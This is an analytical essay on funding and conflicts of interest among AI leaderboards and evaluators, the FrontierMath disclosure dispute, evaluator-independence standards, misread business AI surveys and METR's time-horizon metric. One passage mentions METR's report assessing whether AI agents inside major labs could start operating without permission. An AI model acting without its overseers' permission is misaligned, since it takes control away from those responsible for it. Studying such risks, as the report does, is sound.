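Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) covered its revenue, and SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and The Information covered its latest funding round. Artificial Analysis advertises its services in its *State of AI*, a slide deck on the industry in 2025. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item from Andrew Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, disclosed Ng's stake in Artificial Analysis. Reuters reported that Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI. The two nonprofits, Epoch AI and METR, publish lists of their supporters, Epoch AI in *Funders* and METR on its website.

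| Evaluator | Income | Owners or main backers | Ties to AI developers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | About $100 million in annualised revenue; $250 million raised from investors | Felicis, UC Investments, Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins, Lightspeed and others | OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft are customers | The Next Web, June 2026; SiliconANGLE and The Information, January 2026 |
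| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, custom tests, support for product launches | Investors include Andrew Ng | Sells to AI laboratories and other businesses | *State of AI*, end of 2025; *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, January 2026 |
| Scale AI | Sales of training data and evaluations | Meta, with 49% | Meta is an owner; other developers buy data | Reuters, June 2025 |
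| Epoch AI | Mostly grants, including $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022 | Nonprofit | Projects for or with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| METR | Donations and a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Nonprofit | Free access and tokens from developers, but no money | METR, undated |

Annualised revenue projects sales from a shorter period over a full year, so $100 million means Arena was selling about $8 million of evaluations a month. In December 2025 its annualised revenue was $30 million. Arena's customers pay for what they use, so its income could fall as fast as it rose. A few big laboratories might therefore have leverage over Arena, depending on how much of the total each one spends.

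Some of Arena's owners also hold stakes in the companies it ranks. Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in March 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, which also publishes reports on the AI market, has invested in Mistral and xAI.

Artificial Analysis ranks models and also sells developers "AI Launch Support", which offers "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". A developer can pay for help with publicity from the company that is about to rank its model. This is a stronger reason for caution than an ordinary subscription to market research, though it doesn't mean that paying improves the score.

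Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which gave 96% of the approximately $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts. The foundation's main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch AI doesn't list what AI companies paid for their projects, so outsiders can't work out their share of its income. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money when its work matters most.

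METR has the strictest policy of the five. It accepts no money from AI companies, no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and no payment for its risk assessments. But it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. These are worth money, and a company can stop providing them.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of new and very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems still didn't know.

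Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, asked for it before the November announcement, and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. But the contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, so it does not explain why they were not told.

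The ownership terms matter more for the score. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50. Those 50 form a holdout set that Epoch AI was still finishing in January 2025. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as writing that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it runs its own test on the holdout problems.

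A holdout set shows whether a model does suspiciously well on the problems whose answers its developer has seen, but 50 problems allow only a rough comparison. If the two sets are equally hard and a model solves about 25% of each, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. An unfair advantage of less than about 13 points would therefore escape detection more often than not.

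In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that the released version of o3 had scored only about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it. Differences in testing are a likelier explanation than leaked answers. OpenAI had used far more computing for its headline figure, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score close to 10%. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. The damage came from the secrecy, because mathematicians and readers could not take the arrangement into account until after the result was famous.

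Epoch AI promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and data access from the start. Its project list now includes two more projects for OpenAI, both from 2026, and one is an audit of FrontierMath's data.

### Four ways money could affect a ranking

Money could influence what evaluators test, who gets early access, which results they publish, or the scores themselves. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

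OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath's 300 problems and then used the results to market o3, which shows that a payer can influence what evaluators test. There is no evidence that OpenAI steered the problems towards its model's strengths. But a company can gain an advantage without doing that, by paying for a test in a field where it expects to do well. If a composite index then includes that test, the company's lead on it counts towards the index too, even if everyone involved has been honest.

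Early access is also well documented. OpenAI had FrontierMath's answers, and it tested GPT-5 on Arena under the code name "summit" before release. But Arena allowed private testing before it had a paid service, so developers didn't have to pay for it then. SiliconANGLE reports that the paid service now includes samples of the votes and other feedback behind an evaluation. Singh and colleagues' training experiment suggests that such data can make a model better at Arena-style questions. It is unknown whether paying customers also get more private tests than others.

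The clearest evidence about publication comes, oddly, from the evaluator that takes no money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. A footnote sets out what METR conceded to get access:

- Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before it approved the use of its private information.
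- Companies could remove their own private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these choices. It stands by its conclusions, and unlike under some earlier agreements, the companies had no right to approve the final report. Even so, the footnote shows that refusing companies' money doesn't free an evaluator from pressure, because they can still end its access.

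There is no public evidence that any of the five evaluators has changed a score to please a customer, which is the most serious accusation. That is more reassuring about large changes than small ones, because outsiders are more likely to detect them. Arena publishes its ranking program and some of its votes, and other testers can run many of the same public benchmarks, so outsiders would probably notice a large distortion. They would probably miss a one-point change to an index made up mostly of private tests.

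### Would a biased leaderboard lose its value?

Evaluators can reply that trust is what they sell. If a leaderboard were caught favouring a paying customer, its rankings would become worthless to all its customers, including the one it had favoured. A purely selfish evaluator would therefore cheat only if

gain from the favour > probability of exposure × loss from exposure

If a favour brought in $5 million and exposure would cost $500 million, cheating would be profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 1%. This is a good argument against blatant fraud. It is much weaker against small favours within the margin of error, and it doesn't apply to choices that appear legitimate, such as which benchmark to add next.

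Customers sometimes punish a conflict of interest. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to cut ties with it because of Meta's purchase. But AI companies were worried that Meta might learn about their research plans from the data they ordered, not that Scale AI's benchmarks would favour Meta. Leaving Arena would also be harder than leaving Scale AI, because Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026.

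Medicine has a much longer record of research paid for by companies with a stake in the results. In a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues gathered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. They pooled the comparisons as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results, for example, means that sponsored studies were 27% more likely to have them.

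| Feature of a study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

By the first ratio, if 60% of the other studies found that a treatment worked, about 76% of the sponsored ones would. Yet the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment) and about equally well on other standard checks, such as random allocation. The bias seems to come from decisions that those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or describing a mediocre result generously. For AI evaluation, this suggests worrying less about falsified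 scores than about the choice of tests and what gets published, where there is already some evidence of influence.

The analogy has limits. Drug companies may mostly fund trials of treatments they have good reason to expect will work, in which case bias doesn't explain all of the difference. A sponsor also usually designs a trial around its own product, while a leaderboard gives the same tests to many companies' models. Another laboratory can retest a public AI model in days, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years. The medical evidence therefore applies best to benchmarks a company commissions and scores it announces itself.

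Credit rating agencies are closer to leaderboards, because they grade many companies and also depend on their reputation. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. Throughout that period, Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds. S&P charged investors until mid-1974 and issuers after that.

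While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. The comparison with Moody's largely rules out changes in the economy or the bonds as the cause. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the expected fees were higher or because the issuer's credit was weaker. That pattern is hard to explain without the payments from issuers, even though issuers who pay may also share more information, which could in theory have made the ratings more accurate. It also counts against the argument that concern for their reputation keeps agencies honest, because S&P had a valuable reputation to protect.

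Unlike a bond-rating agency, which can raise one bond's rating without lowering another's, Arena can't move Google up without moving a rival down, and that rival may also be a customer. When several big laboratories pay, their interests partly cancel out. A developer that pays nothing lacks this protection, so Arena is more likely to favour paying customers as a group, at the expense of universities and small companies, than to favour any one customer.

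### Rules for independent evaluators

The most detailed standard so far is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as requiring that evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to a model. They also need enough time and computing power, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.

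AEF-1 requires that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found large gaps in the AEF-1 checklist. One question asks whether any evaluator "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have just left or are about to join. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months.

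While METR was assessing Anthropic in 2026, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic. The checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, since that question did not cover job talks. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, and readers could learn of the talks only because METR disclosed more than the question required.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor of the evaluated company from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an AI research company, would assess it from the inside. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical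 guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects more broadly that the same wealthy people often invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an oil-industry watchdog with similar funding. This is a fair question about public trust, but such ties are only indirect evidence of bias, and they don't show which way the results would lean. A donor with shares in one laboratory might gain from a favourable report on it, while a donor worried about AI risk might prefer an alarming one.

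In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. According to the letter, frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, signed in a personal capacity.

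The letter's conditions are a useful test for public leaderboards, although it doesn't cover them. METR would probably pass. Arena and Artificial Analysis sell services to laboratories they rank, so both would fail if those sales are significant, as Arena's almost certainly are. Meta's 49% stake would be a serious problem for Scale AI, and Epoch AI's result would depend on the size of its contracts. The letter names Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1, and none of them runs a popular leaderboard.

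Access agreements can protect evaluators in ways that disclosure can't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights in advance, so that a developer can't restrict them if the findings are uncomfortable, and rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to a company. The Forum's letter also recommends funding that continues after an unflattering report and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. METR's pilot let every company leave silently, which works against these protections. If one of five companies had dropped out, the report on the other four would have looked complete.

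Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should be paid fairly, as in established industries. METR refuses payment, which is safer for any single assessment, but it depends on donors, and few organisations could raise enough money to do the same. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a compromise in which the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. The evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so the fund would help more with ranking rival companies than with judging whether their products are safe.

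## Surveys and market reports by consultancies and investors

Some investors own shares in an AI company and also publish the survey that names it the market leader. Readers are right to be wary of that, but whom the researchers ask and what they count are often bigger reasons a survey misleads, and headlines usually leave out both.

### Where the 95% came from

The finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail is probably the best-known survey result about AI in business. Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, reported it in Fortune that August, and technology shares fell the same week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, linked the fall to the figure and to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI startups.

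*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reports that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. The 26-page report was published by Project NANDA, a group with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops protocols for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They don't explain how they calculated the 95% figure or which of these three sources it comes from.

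The most likely origin is a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI. One is task-specific tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts.

| Stage reached | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% seems to count every organisation outside the 5% in the last row. But 80% of the organisations had never piloted a task-specific tool, as Wiblin pointed out in a video for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A quarter of the 20% that had piloted one succeeded, so a headline about pilots should have given a failure rate of 75%. The same calculation for general-purpose chatbots gives a failure rate of only 20%. These corrections assume that every percentage in the chart has the same denominator, and Raynovich complains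 in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* that the chart doesn't make this clear.

The executive summary uses the 5% figure for three different things: organisations that get any return, pilots that are "extracting millions in value", and organisations whose tools reached production. A tool in production that costs $60,000 a year and saves $100,000 earns a return without extracting millions.

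The definition of success varies too. A note to the chart counts a tool as successful if users or executives remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead requires deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, with returns assessed six months after the pilot. The research ended in June 2025, so only pilots finished by the end of 2024 could have met that timetable.

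Werbach (2025), a professor at the Wharton business school, describes in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* reading the document several times without finding further support for the 95%. Werbach asked Project NANDA to release its data or retract the report. The data should exist, because the interviewers asked how many pilots an organisation had launched since January 2024, how many it had deployed at scale, and whether it had seen a measurable return. A table of the 52 organisations' answers would settle most of the argument.

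Some of the other numbers are hard to reconcile with the chart. Challapally and colleagues write that tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33% of the time. Any mix of the two would have a success rate of at least 33%, but the chart implies 25%. A looser definition of deployment might explain the difference. However, a table in the same report gives almost identical numbers, 66% and 33%, as shares of all deployments, not as success rates. Estrada then wrote that internal builds succeed "only one-third as often" as purchased tools, which would make their success rate about 22% rather than 33%.

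### Why a bigger sample wouldn't have helped much

Five percent of 52 organisations is between two and three. If the chart is based on the interviews and three organisations succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 16%. That range is wide, but even at the top of it, a large majority of organisations would have had no success with task-specific tools.

The choice of definition makes a much bigger difference. For task-specific tools, the success rate is 5% among all organisations and 25% among those that piloted one. For general-purpose chatbots, it is 40% among all organisations and 80% among those that piloted one. Challapally and colleagues also found that workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. The same document could have supported a headline saying that AI was succeeding in business.

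Who agrees to an interview matters as well. Suppose 10% of all organisations have a successful tool, but these are only half as likely to talk, perhaps because they don't want competitors to copy them. The successful share of the sample would then be

0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%

Interviewing 5,200 organisations in the same way would give a very precise estimate of 5.3%, but the estimate would still be wrong. The bias could also run in the other direction. Challapally told Estrada that companies were often hesitant to share their failure rates, and the report's appendix says that the organisations willing to take part may have been unusual in either direction.

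Correcting the denominator doesn't produce a reliable number. Wiblin's 25% would rest on about ten organisations that had piloted a tool. Three successes out of ten give a confidence interval of 7% to 65%, before accounting for any selection bias. Wiblin accepts that the study is too weak to teach us anything new about AI in business, which is the right conclusion about both the 95% and the 25%.

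### What happened to the details in the press

Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals GenAI Divide* (Ramel, 2025) gave the correct figures, 52 and 153, the next day, but Kahn repeated Estrada's numbers two days after that. Most readers couldn't check the figures because, according to Wiblin, the report wasn't publicly available when the story spread, and the link led to a request form. Werbach filled it in and received nothing.

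The wrong sample sizes made the research look somewhat more reliable than it was. Having 150 interviews instead of 52 would make the margin of error about 40% smaller, but it would not fix the problems with the definition.

A more serious change was that hypothetical spending came to be reported as real. The researchers had asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 between business functions. The report gives the share for sales and marketing as about 70% in one passage and about 50% in others. Estrada wrote that more than half of generative AI budgets "are devoted to" sales and marketing, and BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) put it at around 70% of budgets.

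Project NANDA also had a stake in the report's conclusions. The report blames failures on tools that don't remember or learn, recommends agents that can, and lists NANDA's protocol among the technologies that will make such agents possible. Wiblin adds that all four authors worked on AI agents, one as a product manager at Microsoft and another as a startup founder. Kahn saw no sign that the group had skewed its results. The stake is a better reason to doubt the recommendations than to doubt the 95% figure, because a group with nothing to sell could have made the same mistakes with the denominator.

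### Two investors and two market leaders

The venture capital firms Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz disagree about which AI company leads the business market. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first, with an asterisk disclosing that the firm backs it. Six months later, Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) put OpenAI first. It states near the top that "we are investors in OpenAI".

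| | Menlo Ventures | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2025 | January 2026 |
| Respondents | 150 technical decision-makers | 100 senior executives |
| Companies | Startups with at least $5 million in venture funding; firms with at least 5,000 employees | Very large firms with revenue of at least $500 million; no startups |
| Main measure | Share of AI workloads in production | Share of firms using a company's models in production |
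| Anthropic | 32% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 78% |

Anthropic's seven-point lead in the first survey could easily be due to chance. If Menlo Ventures had picked 150 people at random and each had named one provider, the 95% margin for the lead would be

1.96 × √((0.32 + 0.25 − 0.07²) / 150) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. The true difference could then be anything from a 19-point lead for Anthropic to a five-point lead for OpenAI.

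In the actual survey, respondents divided their workloads between several providers, which tends to shrink the margin of error. But Menlo Ventures then weighted the answers by the scale of each company's application, which increases it. If 15 of the 150 respondents each counted ten times as much as each of the others, the survey would be about as precise as an unweighted survey of 50 people, and the margin would be about 21 points. Menlo Ventures did not publish the weights or a margin of error.

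OpenAI's 34-point lead in the other survey is too big to be chance, since the margin of error for 100 random firms would be at most 16 points. But a vendor chose the executives from its database, and only those whose companies were already deploying AI qualified, so the firms weren't a random sample. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may over-represent advanced users of AI.

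Both surveys could be right, because they counted different things. Suppose 78 firms each send OpenAI's models one million requests a month, and 44 firms each send Anthropic's models three million. OpenAI would have more customers, but Anthropic would handle more requests, 132 million to OpenAI's 78 million. The surveys also covered different companies. Menlo Ventures surveyed people who build AI applications, and estimated that Anthropic had 42% of the market for writing code, twice OpenAI's share. Wang and colleagues left out startups, including those that make AI coding tools.

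The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference between the surveys, because Wang and colleagues also found that OpenAI received about 56% of the firms' spending on models. The dates can't explain it either, since Anthropic was gaining customers and should have done better in the later survey. The most plausible remaining explanation is that the surveys covered different mixes of companies, though the smaller lead may also be partly due to chance.

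Each of the two surveys favoured the company its publisher had invested in. At even odds, this would happen by chance one time in four, so it is only weak evidence of bias. As with industry-funded drug trials, any influence is more likely to be in the choice of comparison than in false numbers. For example, a firm can honestly decide to include or exclude startups while knowing roughly which choice will suit its portfolio.

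The headlines left out most of these distinctions. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), a press release published by The National Law Review, paired a spending total with a ranking that Menlo Ventures had based on usage, "not spend". The $8.4 billion excludes revenue from ChatGPT and Claude Code, and Menlo Ventures doesn't show how it calculated the total. In Germany, heise online's *Changing of the guard* called Anthropic the new market leader among US companies, though Menlo Ventures' description of its sample doesn't mention a country.

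Wang and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had grown "25% in enterprise penetration" since May 2025, to 44%. This could mean a rise of 25 percentage points, from 19%, or a 25% increase, from 35%. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* repeated the 25% without clarifying which was meant.

### What companies actually paid for

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see which AI companies its customers pay. In January 2026, when Andreessen Horowitz published its survey, 35.9% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved ahead in April, 34.4% to 32.3%. It still led in October, 44.8% to 40.6%, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

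These payments support Wang and colleagues' finding that OpenAI had more business customers at the start of 2026, but they also show how quickly such a finding can go out of date. They can't confirm or refute Menlo Ventures' ranking, because a count of customers doesn't measure workloads.

A follow-up survey by Menlo Ventures in December 2025 gave Anthropic 40% and OpenAI 27%. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) describes these as shares of spending only by developers who connect their software directly to a model. The change from 32% to 40% is therefore not evidence of growth. The follow-up is also weak confirmation of the earlier survey, because Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic shareholder, ran both.

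Revenue shares could differ greatly from either count. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive. In a group of 1,000 businesses with that distribution, if the ten biggest spenders all used Anthropic and the other 990 all used OpenAI, Anthropic would have 1% of the customers and 80% of the revenue.

Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. Much of the AI spending among Ramp's customers therefore seems to come from the kind of company that Wang and colleagues left out. This complicates their reason for focusing on large enterprises, which was that these hold most of the money in IT budgets. Ramp's customers are more likely than most businesses to adopt new technology early, so spending may be less concentrated elsewhere. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI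 on business adoption* (2026) itself warned against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader.

### Do 20%, 51% or 90% of businesses use AI?

Three well-known sources gave very different AI adoption rates for spring 2026. The definitions below come mostly from *AI adoption in 2026* by Benaich (2026), who works for the investment firm Air Street Capital. Ramp's April figure comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026).

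| Source | Rate | Who | What counts as adoption | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 19.8% | Representative sample of US businesses | Using AI in any business function in the past two weeks | To May 3 |
| Ramp | 50.6% | US businesses that use Ramp | Paying for an AI product during the month | April |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May 4 to June 8 |

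Company size probably explains much of the gap between the Census Bureau's and McKinsey's figures. The Census Bureau's figure counts each business once, and most businesses are small, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

Imagine 1,000 businesses, of which ten are very large and all use AI, while 19% of the other 990 do. The overall rate is 19.8%, just as in the Census Bureau's survey. If 36% of a survey's respondents came from the ten large businesses and the rest from the others, the result would be

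0.36 × 100% + 0.64 × 19% ≈ 48%

Company size alone could therefore more than double the rate. The rest of the difference from 90% would have to come from medium-sized companies, the other countries, the looser definition and a greater willingness to answer a survey about AI among people whose companies use it.

Ramp's AI adoption rate is two and a half times the Census Bureau's, even though Ramp misses free tools and AI features inside other software, which should make its rate too low. Some of the gap may come from companies that pay for AI nobody has used in the past two weeks, but the main reason is probably that Ramp's customers are unusual.

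A figure for one company's customers is easily repeated as a figure for all businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes Ramp's series under the careful title "Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Ramp Businesses". But *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the bank's FRED Blog, said that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September. The post mentioned that the index misses free tools, but it referred readers to the notes under the graphs for how well Ramp's customers represent American businesses. Only the Census Bureau's figure has a suitable sample for a claim about all US businesses.

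Ramp's sample may also be changing. In May, VentureBeat reported that the index covered more than 50,000 businesses, and Benaich put the number at more than 85,000 by the end of October. Ramp's adoption rate rose from 50.6% in April to 55.9% in September. If both counts describe the same sample, an adoption rate of about 63% among the newcomers would account for the whole rise, even if adoption among the original customers had not changed.

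JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, so the adoption rate among a fixed group of businesses can't fall. Suppose a different tenth of all businesses subscribes each year and cancels before the next. In the third year, 30% are adopters, though only 10% are paying. JPMorganChase reports current users separately, which avoids the problem if readers notice the difference between "adopters" and "users".

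None of these rates measures whether AI pays off. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on their organisation's operating profit. This does not necessarily contradict Project NANDA's claim a year earlier of zero return for 95%, because McKinsey counted any positive effect, while Project NANDA looked for a "marked and sustained" one. McKinsey also relied on respondents to guess what profits would have been without AI.

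### A forecast that came due

Consultancies also predict how AI projects will turn out, but the same problems of definition make their predictions hard to score. BigDATAwire reported a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, under the headline "Gartner Warns 30% of GenAI Initiatives Will Be Abandoned by 2025". Kahn reported in August 2025 that S&P Global found companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. That figure makes the forecast right if Gartner meant at least 30%, but 12 points too low if 30% was its best estimate.

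The comparison is rough, since a pilot is only one kind of initiative. In other accounts of the S&P Global survey, 42% is the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects, so Fortune's description of the figure may be inaccurate. Kahn also cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. If every such pilot counts as abandoned, the 30% figure was far too low.

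The abandonment rate also depends on when projects start. Suppose companies start 100 projects in 2024 and abandon 42 of them by the end of 2025, a rate of 42%. If they also start 100 projects in December 2025, which nobody has had time to abandon, the rate falls to 21%. A forecast of at least 30% then fails, even though the first 100 projects turned out the same. A forecast can be scored only if it specifies which projects count and how long each one has to succeed.

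Customers don't always predict their own behaviour well either. The firms in Andreessen Horowitz's survey expected to spend an average of $3.9 million on AI applications but spent nearly $6 million. According to EMARKETER, the same executives projected that OpenAI's share of their model spending would fall only from 56% to 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each. Ramp's data isn't a direct test of this projection, because it covers different companies and counts customers instead of dollars. But between January and October, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic more than doubled, while the share paying OpenAI rose by less than five points. If large firms moved even part of the way in the same direction, the executives expected far too little change.

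## How scores become claims about trends

A table of scores shows which models did best on certain tests at a certain time. Claims such as "doubling every few months" or "three months behind" rest on further assumptions. A percentage can't keep doubling because it stops at 100, and doubling an Elo score is meaningless because the scale has no meaningful zero, so an analyst first has to find a quantity that can double. To compare models over time, the analyst also has to decide which models to count and how to match scores when the tests have changed.

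### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A task that took one expert an hour and another four hours therefore counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

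P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If β is 0.6, the agent should succeed on 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, would be about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

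The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success on tasks of that length is about 50% on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

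To get a trend, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and fits a straight line, which assumes that the doubling time is constant. In March 2025 it reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2024. In January 2026 it switched to a larger set of tasks, and that change alone shortened its estimate for the period since 2023 by about a fifth, from about 5.4 months to 4.3. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake, which changed some of its measurements again.

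An outside reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That interval corresponds to horizons growing about fivefold to more than ninefold in a year. The true uncertainty is larger, because the reanalysis treated the human task times as exact.

### What happens near the ceiling

Time horizons are hardest to estimate for the newest models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the task set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the margin of error is often a factor of two in both directions. A model that passes most of the longest tasks has a horizon beyond nearly all the data, so the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve.

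Suppose the ten longest tasks each take 20 hours and β is 0.6. If these tasks alone determined where the curve lay, a model that passed six of them would have a horizon of about 32 hours. Passing a seventh would raise the horizon by 21 hours, to 53.

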